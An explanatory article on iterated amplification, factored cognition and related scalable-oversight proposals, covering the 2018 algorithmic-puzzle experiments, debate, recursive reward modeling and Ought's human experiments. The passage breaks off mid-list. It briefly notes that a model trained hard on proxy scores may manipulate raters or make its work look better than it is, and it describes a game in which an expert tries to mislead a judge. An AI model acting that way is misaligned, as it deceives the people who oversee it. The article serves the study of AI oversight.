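# Iterated amplification and factored cognition, from algorithmic puzzles to language models

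## What iterated amplification and factored cognition propose

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge unaided. An overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the model being trained, and combines their answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Each round starts with a somewhat better model, so the overseer can take on somewhat harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and reported its first experiments.

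Iterated amplification rests on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be broken into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. Both ideas belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls much the same thing "amplified oversight".

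### Tasks that nobody can grade

A model learns from a training signal, such as labels, rewards or some other measure of how well it is doing. In a game of Go, a program can produce this signal by counting the score. For labeling images or driving a car well, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the attempt. Christiano and colleagues were interested in harder tasks, such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or designing a transit system. One person cannot do these jobs, or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. A model could in principle learn from long-term outcomes instead, but in transit planning each data point would take about ten years to arrive.

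When a task has no direct training signal, developers usually substitute a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want. For example, they might use user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a model trained hard to raise satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate the people who give them, or to make its work look better than it is. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what models can learn.

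In 2018 this was largely a worry about the future, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat it as a present difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that much AI safety research consists of such tasks, because nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system will behave well once it is in use. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people to rate items from eight datasets that resemble oversight work, such as spotting deception or an agent's unsafe plan. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% of 3,957 items right, against 65.3% for an AI model on its own, so human judgment is not a reliable standard for checking this kind of material. The team deliberately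 chose tasks on which models often fail, and the results are little guide to easier oversight.

### One round, on a transit system

Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer and X for the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system in which H and several copies of X work together on a question. In an amplification step, H answers a question by asking copies of the current X subquestions and combining their answers. In distillation, X learns to produce the slower composite system's answers directly.

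Their worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. Partway through training, X can already give a decent estimate of what a similar project cost, but it can offer only a snap judgment about which design is better. H breaks that question into subquestions: how the designs compare in usefulness, how they compare in total cost, and what risks or other problems each one has. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion, and H can wait for one answer before deciding what to ask next. H then combines the answers, which takes factual knowledge as well as value judgments about which risks are acceptable and how much money a shorter wait at the bus stop is worth.

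The step produces a transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), containing the original question Q, the k subquestions and their answers, and H's final answer A. Distillation uses only Q and A, training X by ordinary supervised learning to predict A from Q. X should then answer the comparison question directly, nearly as well as H and the copies did together, and H can use this improved X in the next round.

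H splits the subquestions in the same way. When the question is "compare the total cost", H splits it into construction costs, maintenance costs, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to trade costs now against costs later. H then splits construction costs into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. The splitting ends at leaf tasks, which are small enough for H to do without help. X learns these first. At the start of training X answers at random, so its help is worthless and H in effect works alone. X learns the simple answers that H can give alone, H uses X's help with simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, X learns those answers in turn, and the process repeats. For this to work, X must practice on the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, and the system's designer must choose a suitable spread of questions.

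Each amplification step splits one question once and relies on X to answer the subquestions, so nobody ever builds the full tree of questions. If every question has three subquestions and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the full tree holds 88,573 questions, but an amplification step needs only three answers from X. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the finished model approximates the behavior of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

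Two techniques reduce the overseer's work. One is to train another model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. H′ then generates most of the training data in H's place. It must keep learning as long as X changes, because H responds differently to good subanswers than to bad ones. The other technique manages context, the material a worker can see while doing one piece of a task. For example, a question may come with a hundred-page design document that H has no time to read. H looks up small parts as needed and tries to split the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the document, until each of the smallest pieces depends on an isolated fact.

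### Where the goal comes from

This loop uses neither ground-truth answers nor an external reward. The standard for a good transit system is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the answers. X is supposed to learn that standard while it learns the skill to meet it. The more familiar alternative is to write a reward function first and then train a capable system to maximize it, which reintroduces the proxy problem.

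The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the scheme behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure consults the network many times while looking ahead to find a better move than its first guess. The network is then trained to suggest that better move immediately. The search corresponds to amplification, and the training to distillation. The difference is that the rules of Go determine who won. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, whereas amplification builds one from scratch.

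That difference also has a drawback. In Go, a network that develops bad habits loses games, and the losses correct it. If H combines subanswers badly, or if X learns a plausible mistake early and passes it upward, no final score exposes the error. Error accumulation, the growth of mistakes as answers to subtasks feed into higher ones, is therefore a bigger worry for amplification than for the similar method used in games.

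### The key assumption

Christiano and colleagues say the method's key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy of X. Splitting the task need not be efficient, and the improvement can be small, because "it just needs to help *at all*". If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn something from the combined system.

The assumption has to hold in every round, for each new and stronger X. Once the team does no better than X alone, X can learn nothing more from it and progress stops. Imperfect distillation makes the requirement stricter. If an amplification step improves the answers by some amount *a*, and X loses an amount *d* in learning to reproduce them, X improves only while *a* is greater than *d*. A very slight advantage for the team is therefore enough only if X copies the team very faithfully.

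OpenAI is more concrete about what the person must be able to do. Given a piece of the task, they must be able to identify its clear, smaller components, and they must also be able to do very small instances unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI's example is defending a network of servers and routers, which splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Whoever works on the interactions needs to know a good deal about both kinds of attack, and the more of a task's difficulty lies in such interactions, the less dividing it helps.

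The 2018 paper supports the assumption by pointing to human organizations, which often outperform individuals, and argues that copies of X are easier to organize than people. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or office politics to manage. The comparison is encouraging but loose. Employees share years of background that a copy of X answering one subquestion may lack. Bowkis and colleagues also note that AI systems with shared weights and training data tend to produce correlated outputs, and they doubt that existing oversight methods have a good way of combining correlated evidence. If X overrates a transit design because of some quirk in its training, several copies may overrate it for the same reason, and H will see agreement that comes from a single repeated mistake.

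### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

*Factored Cognition*, a project of the research nonprofit Ought, uses a thought experiment to explore how far a team could get if none of its members ever saw the whole problem. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer questions by looking up facts, doing some calculations and weighing a few considerations. You probably could not say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if you had never encountered that area of physics. In the thought experiment, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself.

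Together, the hundred assistants spend 25 hours thinking. If each of them gets a hundred assistants of their own, the new layer adds 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, yet nobody spends more than 15 minutes. A physicist who spends a year on supersymmetry builds up intuitions and brings them to the next problem, but the tree can pass along only what somebody wrote down in a question or an answer. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that these written questions and answers are enough, at least for most of the thinking that matters.

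Ought wanted the pieces to be so small for a practical reason. Training a model on deliberation requires data that captures deliberation, and the only concrete way the group knew to get it was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model can then imitate those actions, and a system can apply the learned behavior repeatedly.

If the layers of assistants never end, the result is an idealization that Christiano named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH answers any question exactly as a certain person would if that person could consult HCH. Unrolling this definition gives an infinite tree of copies of the person, each consulting further copies. In the notation of the 2018 paper, HCH is a model X for which X = Amplify^H(X), meaning that X already answers as the overseer would with the help of copies of X. Nobody could run an infinite tree, but it shows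 what iterated amplification would approach if every distillation were perfect. Critics have questioned whether even this ideal version would be capable or safe.

### Debate, recursive reward modeling and process supervision

Other proposals from the same years divide the overseer's work differently. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a zero-sum game in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which model said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debate follows a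 single path through the tree of possible arguments, and an opponent with an incentive to find the weak spot chooses that path. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage over amplification, because debate could still work where no human overseer could think of the right subquestion. They added that amplification could gain the same advantage by training its question-asker as an adversary.

Recursive reward modeling divides up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to score behavior, and an agent then trains to earn high scores. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this process, with agent Aₖ₋₁ helping the person evaluate agent Aₖ. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistant models summarize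 the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the person scores the novel with that help. Leike and colleagues considered the scheme an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. It has the additional requirement that the list of aspects to check be exhaustive, because the writing agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next.

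A broader distinction, between outcome-based training and process-based supervision, applies to all of these schemes. Outcome-based training rewards a model for its final result, whatever steps led there, while process-based supervision judges the steps themselves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school problems. Without reward models, the two approaches gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for models trained on correct final answers and 22.3% for models trained to imitate worked solutions. They differed more in how often a correct answer rested on faulty reasoning, which a grader who checked only the answers would mostly have missed. The best model trained by reinforcement directly on final answers had at least one bad step in 12.4% of its correctly answered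 solutions, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) links process supervision to factored cognition, because supervising the process of a long task requires first breaking it into short tasks that make sense on their own. Iterated amplification does not fit neatly on this spectrum. People can inspect H's subquestions and reasons in every amplification step, but X trains only on the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues say the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the overseer. They count this flexibility as a strength, because solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving it in separate pieces. It also means that the tree of subquestions may not show how the trained model reasons.

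### Three claims that can come apart

The case for decomposition as a form of oversight combines several claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for all. The most basic claim is that a person or a model can split a task into pieces that need little context, and that the answers to those pieces are enough to answer the whole task. For the transit comparison, this means that cost, usefulness and risk can be assessed by workers who know little of one another's findings.

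Splitting must also make models more capable. H with several copies of X has to outperform a single X, and X has to keep most of the gain after distillation. A task might split well and still fail this condition if a model that takes in the whole problem at once does just as well or better, in which case splitting only adds work.

The most important claim for safety is that splitting a task keeps the work checkable, so that a person who could not judge the answer as a whole can judge it by checking the pieces. But splitting can make a model more capable without making its work checkable. A model might do far better by dividing its work among a thousand copies of itself, yet leave a record that no one has the time or knowledge to check. Every piece might also pass inspection while the error lies in how the pieces fit together, as with an attack that uses servers and routers together.

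In the 2018 experiments, models learned five algorithmic puzzles almost as quickly through iterated amplification as from correct answers. These results bear on some of the claims above much more than others. A hand-written program replaced H and divided up every problem, so the experiments could not test whether people can divide up real tasks.

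## The 2018 experiments on five algorithmic puzzles

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check, which makes it hard to test. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran their first experiments on puzzles that an ordinary computer program can solve. They withheld the correct answers during training by amplification and used them afterwards to measure how well the models did. OpenAI described the puzzles as having direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

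OpenAI said it started small because tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and a human overseer would have introduced complications. A hand-written program therefore replaced the human overseer, H. The aim was to match supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on correct answers. Matching it would count as success because amplification has less information to work with.

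### The puzzles

In each puzzle, X receives a block of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. H does not see the whole context, but it can ask X subquestions. It can also ask "primitive questions", which look up a single fact and always return the correct answer. The table describes the puzzles at full size.

| Puzzle | Context | Main question | What H can look up | How H splits the question |
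|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 elements | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Where σ sends one element | Apply σ half as many times, then do so again, with one extra lookup if k is odd |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers, and 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | The definition of x, or one value of f | Find y, find z, then look up f(y, z) |
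| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits | What is the sum of f over all strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**`? | The value of f for one string | Put 0 in the first open place, then 1, and add the two sums |
| Union find | 64 vertices in 8 separate trees, with one labeled vertex in each tree | What is the label of the tree containing x? | A random neighbor of x, whether two vertices are connected, and any label on x | Find a vertex on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that vertex's label (simplified) |
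| Shortest path | 64 vertices joined by 128 one-way edges | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbor of x, or whether an edge runs from x to y | Find the first vertex on the path, then ask for the distance from there (simplified) |

Christiano and colleagues note that answering these questions with H's rules alone, by repeatedly splitting each one to try to reach simple lookups, would be inefficient for every puzzle. In sequential assignments, someone with a notepad can work down the list of 64 definitions and calculate each variable once. The branches of H's tree have no shared notepad, so if two variables both depend on a third, H evaluates the third twice, along with everything it depends on, and the repetition multiplies at each level. In wildcard search, H would have to look up all 64 strings that match a pattern with all six places open. X therefore has to learn a faster way of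 reaching the answer than the one H demonstrates.

### One question worked by hand

A permutation sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, and no two elements to the same one. Training began with eight elements, so suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The question σ¹³(1) is where element 1 ends up after thirteen applications of σ.

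The number 13 is twice 6 plus 1, so H splits the question like this:

σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1)))

H first asks X for σ⁶(1). If X has learned to answer such questions, it returns 3. H then asks X for σ⁶(3), and X returns 8. Last, H asks the primitive question σ(8), whose answer is 5. H gives 5 as its final answer, and the original question and this answer become a training example for X.

X learned to answer σ⁶ questions in the same way. When H received σ⁶(1) as a separate question, H split it into σ³(σ³(1)), and X supplied σ³(1) = 2 and then σ³(2) = 3. H can answer σ³(1) without X, using three lookups (1 → 4, 4 → 7, 7 → 2). The full tree for σ¹³(1) contains two questions about σ⁶, four about σ³ and thirteen lookups, but the amplification step for σ¹³(1) used only two answers from X and one lookup.

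The rule for splitting a question is simple because the models received the exponent in binary, where 13 is 1101, 6 is 110 and 3 is 11. H removes the last digit of the exponent and, if that digit was a 1, applies σ one extra time at the end. A model can learn this rule from a modest number of examples. Amplification uses it to teach X a much harder skill, which is following an element through as many as 63 steps of an unfamiliar permutation in one go.

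Suppose X wrongly gives σ⁶(1) as 7. H then asks for σ⁶(7), receives the correct answer 1, looks up σ(1) and answers 4. The final answer is wrong even though every later step was right, and nothing in H's procedure for this puzzle would reveal the mistake.

### Four processes running together

Training ran four processes in parallel. In the first, the program H answered sampled questions with X's help, and the system recorded each of H's decisions. The second trained the imitation overseer H′ on those records to predict H's subquestions and final answers. In the third, H′ did H's job, answering many more questions with X's help. The fourth trained X to predict the answers H′ produced.

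The processes overlapped so that H′ could keep up with changes in X. Early in training, X's answers were mostly nonsense. When they contradicted one another or weren't enough to determine an answer, H returned a special symbol, "?".

X was also learning from answers it had helped produce, so a sudden change in X could disrupt its own training data. To reduce this effect, Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions with an average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches of training examples, rather than with the newest version. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

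X was a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, but it had no prior training on language. Its inputs used a vocabulary of only 10 to 30 symbols. Six layers processed the context, and three more answered questions about it. X could process a context once and reuse the result for every question and subquestion, which made training about ten times faster.

This shortcut affects what the experiments can show about factored cognition. Each copy of X had access to the whole permutation or graph when it answered a subquestion, and only H and H′ worked with a narrow view. In Ought's thought experiment, by contrast, nobody sees the whole problem.

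### From size 8 to size 64

Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the size increased each time X reached 85% accuracy on its training examples, up to a maximum of 64. Half of the new puzzles were the current size and the rest were usually smaller, so X kept training on sizes it had already learned.

The 85% threshold applied to how often X agreed with the answers from H′ and its helpers, not how often X was correct, so the schedule needed no outside source of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues left out examples whose answer was "?", because X could predict these easily without learning the puzzle.

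The mix of questions also mattered. In permutation powering, a fifth of the questions asked for σ² or σ³, another fifth for powers from 4 to 7, and so on up to the range from 32 to 63, so every subquestion that H might ask also came up regularly in X's training.

Christiano and colleagues regard the need to increase puzzle size gradually as unrelated to amplification, since supervised learning needed it too, even with all the correct answers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why training on gradually harder examples can matter so much on such problems. It studies a related task, in which a model must learn to apply k permutations in a row, alternating between known permutations and fixed hidden ones. For a broad class of learning methods with a realistic amount of computation, training only on the final answers takes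 a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. Training first on single steps, then on chains of two, four and eight, reduces this to a polynomial number.

The 2018 puzzle has no hidden permutations, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the doubling schedule is H's halving rule in reverse, which suggests that much of the benefit of splitting comes from the easier practice questions it supplies. Supervised learning also moved from easier to harder questions, so comparing the two methods measures how much is lost by training without correct answers. It does not separate the benefit of practicing in the right order from the benefit of having an overseer.

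### How errors build up

Permutation powering is simple enough that we can calculate how errors accumulate. To find σ³²(x), H needs two answers about σ¹⁶, which depend on four answers about σ⁸, eight about σ⁴ and sixteen about σ². Suppose X answers each σ² question correctly 99% of the time, makes no other mistakes, and its errors are independent. The chance that all sixteen answers are right is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. For σ³² to be right 99% of the time, X would need about 99.94% accuracy on σ².

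This calculation assumes perfect distillation. If X also has a 1% chance of making a mistake each time it reproduces one of the higher answers, the number of possible mistakes rises from 16 to 31, and accuracy on σ³² falls to about 73%.

Real errors may not be independent, which can help on this puzzle. Suppose element x returns to its starting point after four applications of σ. The sixteen questions about σ² then include only two different ones, each asked eight times. If X always gives the same answer to the same question, only two answers can be wrong, and X gets σ³²(x) right about 98% of the time.

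Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of splitting in permutation powering. As expected, X was always less accurate than the composite system it was imitating, and the composite system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level below, because it needed X to get several answers right at once.

The errors did not grow out of control, partly because H can work out σ² and σ³ from lookups alone. The composite system's accuracy on those questions soon approached 100%, so training on these answers could keep correcting X's mistakes. As X got better at σ², the training examples for σ⁴ improved, then those for σ⁸, and so on. If a fallible person or model had answered the simplest questions, a consistent mistake in those answers could have spread to the higher powers in the same way, with nothing to correct it.

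### Shortest path, where the question does not shrink

Shortest path has no rule as simple as halving an exponent, which always leaves a smaller question. To find the distance from x to y, H first checks whether an edge leads from x to y. If so, the distance is 1. If not, H asks X for z, the first vertex on the shortest path, and checks that an edge leads from x to z. If there is no such edge, H returns "?". Otherwise, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1.

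This works only if X can find a good z, and H has no way to split that question into smaller ones. When H has to name the first vertex on the path from x to y, it begins by asking X exactly the same question. It then finds a second candidate, either by asking X again or by looking up a random neighbor of x. H rejects any candidate that x has no edge to, and if both fail this test it returns a random neighbor. If both pass, H asks X how far each one is from the destination and chooses the closer. (The published procedure has H ask for the distance to z, which is itself one of the candidates. This is evidently a slip for y.)

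For example, suppose one route from A to D goes through B, and a longer one goes through C and then E. X wrongly outputs C as the first vertex after A. H happens to draw B as the second candidate. X then outputs a distance to D of two steps from C and one step from B, so H answers B, and X trains on that better answer.

Here H improves a guess rather than dividing the problem into smaller parts. A program that followed this procedure literally would never finish, because its first step is to call itself on the original question. In training, X answers that question with its current guess, and H only has to improve on the guess some of the time. The adjacency checks catch impossible answers, but when both candidates are possible, H relies on X's own distance estimates to choose between them.

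*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the procedure to dynamic programming, which builds solutions to large problems from stored solutions to smaller ones. For shortest paths, the usual rule takes the shortest distance to each vertex next to the destination, adds the length of the last step, and keeps the smallest total. H's procedure uses a similar relationship between distances, but it compares only two candidates at a time and gets its solutions to smaller problems from a neural network, which may be wrong.

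### Nearly as good as correct answers

X learned all five puzzles. Its accuracy came close to that of models trained on the correct answers, and Christiano and colleagues report "at worst a modest slowdown". They tested the models on puzzles that had not appeared in training. A third of these were size 64, a third were size 8, and the rest were in between. They report that the curves looked essentially the same on the most difficult puzzles reached so far, which suggests that the mix of sizes did not hide poor results on large puzzles. They did not test puzzles larger than size 64, so the results do not show whether what X learned would carry over to larger ones.

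Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The extra computation went into producing the answers, each of which required three to ten calls to both X and H′. The system used each answer about ten times in training, which limited the total computation. A second machine produced answers while the first one trained, so the runs took no more wall-clock time.

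Amplification needed far less expert help than supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed 6,000 calls to the program H for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. Even for shortest path, that is several hundred times fewer. Union find and shortest path, which have the most complicated rules for splitting, needed the most calls. Five puzzles are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for H′ to need more examples of a more complicated procedure.

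Each training run for X used between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, and by the end a single batch contained several thousand questions. Allowing for the repeated use of each answer, X must have trained on roughly tens of millions of different ones. H′ and X produced these answers, so no expert had to. H′ also relied on a very large number of primitive questions, which the figures for calls to H do not include. These took almost no effort to answer in the puzzles, because a program could read the answer straight from the context. In a real task, someone might have to read part of a document or inspect a line of a log file each time.

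Christiano and colleagues expected real tasks to require far more examples of splitting, but thought that learning to split would still usually be much easier than learning to solve. They reasoned that splitting a task with X's help must be easier than solving it without help. It can hardly be harder, since an overseer who can solve the task alone can ignore X, but it may not be much easier. Removing a binary digit is far easier than calculating σ⁶³, but choosing the right questions to ask about a transit system may take much of the expertise needed to design one.

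The strongest result is that training was stable. On all five puzzles, X improved and came close to the performance of a model trained on the correct answers throughout, even though X had no outside reward and trained on answers that depended on its own earlier ones. It could have settled into confident but wrong answers that H′ then reinforced. This supports the claim that a way of splitting questions, together with reliable answers to the simplest ones, can replace a training signal for the hard ones.

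A model can sometimes progress from easy problems to hard ones without an overseer to divide them up, at least where the problems come in sizes that increase in small steps. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models trained on their own outputs gradually progressed from easy arithmetic and maze problems to hard ones, without being given correct answers to the hard ones. The models relied on their ability to generalize to problems slightly harder than those they could already solve.

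### A program in place of a person

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications, the most important of which is replacing the human overseer with a program. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up interesting, realistic tasks, and whether a model could learn to imitate the messy ways people would do it. The program, H, had a suitable rule for every question and applied it without mistakes. A person comparing transit designs would have to invent the subquestions and might leave out an important one.

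Another simplification was to use puzzles with computable answers, which made the experiments easy to run and the results easy to measure. It also made the rules for splitting a problem checkable. Anyone who knows how to calculate a shortest path can confirm that a proposed splitting rule leads to the right distance. Nobody could confirm this for the tasks that motivated the method, and a plausible rule might consistently lead X to the wrong answer.

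X also learned by imitating answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the composite system to learn a reward function, then train X to maximize it. This would bring back some of the danger of proxies, because X might find answers that score well for bad reasons. Training by imitation favors such answers much less, so the stability of the 2018 runs is weak evidence about whether training with rewards would be stable.

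The last simplification on the list concerns the distribution of questions. For the puzzles, the designers could work out in advance which subquestions would arise, even several levels down, and choose a mix that covered them. In a realistic project, they might start with questions that people care about and would then have to find out what subquestions those lead to.

Evans and colleagues point to a further limit. Each puzzle had its own newly trained model, and each question split only into smaller questions of the same kind, as when a shortest-path problem led to other shortest-path problems. They proposed high-school mathematics as a next step because its subproblems are more varied. Given g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, a student who wants the slope of f at x = 1 can write f as the polynomial 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substitute 1 to get 9. A single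 model would have to learn all three operations and when to use each. Evans and colleagues were not working on this project themselves, but outlined it in the hope that others would take it up.

They also warn that distillation can fail even when a task is split perfectly. Multiplication of large numbers can be split into smaller multiplications and additions, but a small, simple neural network cannot learn to do it in a single pass, even when trained on correct answers. More generally, one call to a model cannot always reproduce the result of an exponentially growing tree of calls. The supervised runs confirmed that X could learn all five puzzles from correct answers, so success on them is little evidence about tasks where the composite system can find the answer but X cannot learn to give it directly.

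According to Evans and colleagues, the 2018 paper was still the only published implementation of iterated amplification in July 2019, and nobody had published comparable research on tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI had said it planned to bring in human overseers later. By July 2019, Ought and OpenAI had run preliminary experiments in which people took the place of the models.

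## Experiments in which people worked on pieces of a task

The 2018 puzzle experiments replaced the human overseer with a program, whereas Ought replaced the models with people, who had to split questions and answer the pieces themselves. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from June 2019, explains that machine learning could not yet answer complex questions in ordinary language. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes two attempts to automate the splitting with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One system split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, searched Google for the pieces and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. The other learned to split up estimation questions, such as how many cells a certain tiny frog has, and its steps matched a person's 15% of the time.

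Using people was also expected to make failures easier to interpret. A weak model may get a piece of a task wrong because of its own limits, even if the task was split well, whereas a capable adult is more likely to fail because the piece was too hard or came with too little context.

Ought's main tool was Mosaic, a web app in which each participant opened a workspace containing one question. The participant could take notes, ask subquestions or give an answer. Other people received the subquestions in their own workspaces and saw no other part of the question tree. A question could include a pointer, a link to a longer text that participants opened as needed, so someone could ask about a whole book without pasting it in.

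By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal trials with one user at a time. A person who splits a question and then answers all the subquestions remembers the whole problem, so Ought could not learn from these trials how much harder the work becomes when context is missing. By December, Ought (2018) had added a scheduler for several users, time budgets that participants could use themselves or pass on to subquestions, and limits on how many characters went in and out of a workspace. It had also added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, who answered subquestions directly when the experimenters would have learned little from watching people split them further.

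In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds for each workspace. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but splitting it up raised this to at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

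The extra time is a smaller problem for iterated amplification than it seems, because an amplification step never runs the whole tree. It matters much more whether people who see only pieces of the task can reach the right answer, and the one-hour sessions were too short to determine that.

### Ten-minute turns on programming puzzles

In Relay, Ought's other experiment that autumn, volunteers worked in sequence instead of in a tree. They took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to the next player, who had not seen any of the earlier work before their turn. A player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

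By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, working for about 47 hours. They solved four puzzles, or 10%. (A later tally lists 103 programmers and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.) Only 25 puzzles got five or more turns, and the success rate among those was at most 16%. The average puzzle received about 70 minutes of work, which is how long one person might have needed to solve it alone. The relay was probably less efficient than a single programmer, though nobody ran a rigorous comparison.

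Players spent much of their time on handovers. The notes for some puzzles ran to ten pages, and reading them could take a whole ten-minute turn. The longest chain had 41 players, but none of them fixed a bug in a single line of code. Ten minutes was very little time to understand the puzzle and the program and find the mistake. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

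These results are hard to interpret as evidence about decomposition. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, so a failure might have come from splitting the work or from lack of skill. Most players were new to the format and needed several attempts to learn to leave the next player in a better position instead of making as much progress as they could. The relay was also an easier test than factored cognition calls for, because players could see the whole puzzle and all the notes and were limited only in time.

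### From answering questions to judging answers

Until March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments divided up tasks to complete them. Ought then had participants divide up the work of judging answers that someone else had supplied. It called this factored evaluation.

Ought's example is a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert recommends it, another advises against it, and the person cannot tell who is right. They can ask which factors matter and how surgery compares with glasses on each one, but those answers may be hard to judge too. Eventually they reach a question they can check by reading, such as which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. Ought hopes that people can build up from checks like this to a verdict on the experts' original answers.

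Ought had several reasons for the switch. If experts or models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce them through decomposition. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and producing anything interesting in pieces had required enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, a judge's choice between two answers can serve as a reward in training, while a demonstration gives a model something to copy but no measure of how bad a particular departure from it is.

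The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a Pitchfork critic thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole text. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge chose between their answers in the same way, until a judge could decide without asking any questions. The malicious expert could mislead, but could not invent quotations or lie about where quotations appeared in the text.

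By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced a verdict. To keep games finite, Ought introduced a version in which the experts followed only the most interesting branch and conceded the rest, which made the game similar to debate.

Ought had also expected people to develop good questioning strategies as they played. Participants mostly found tactics that suited Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game, and Ought's own staff struggled to devise general strategies. This matters because the 2018 puzzles came with a correct splitting rule, whereas here people had to find one, and part-time players with feedback on their wins and losses did not. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in logic and probability would have to work on the problem full time.

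### Forty-nine arguments about films

One strategy from the game was to have the experts set out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. Ought built its next experiment around arguments of this kind and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, which could be true or false as long as the expert was at least 90% sure which. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert picked out quotations to undermine each step. The result was a claim tree, which judges saw at one of three depths:

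- At depth 0 they saw the claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
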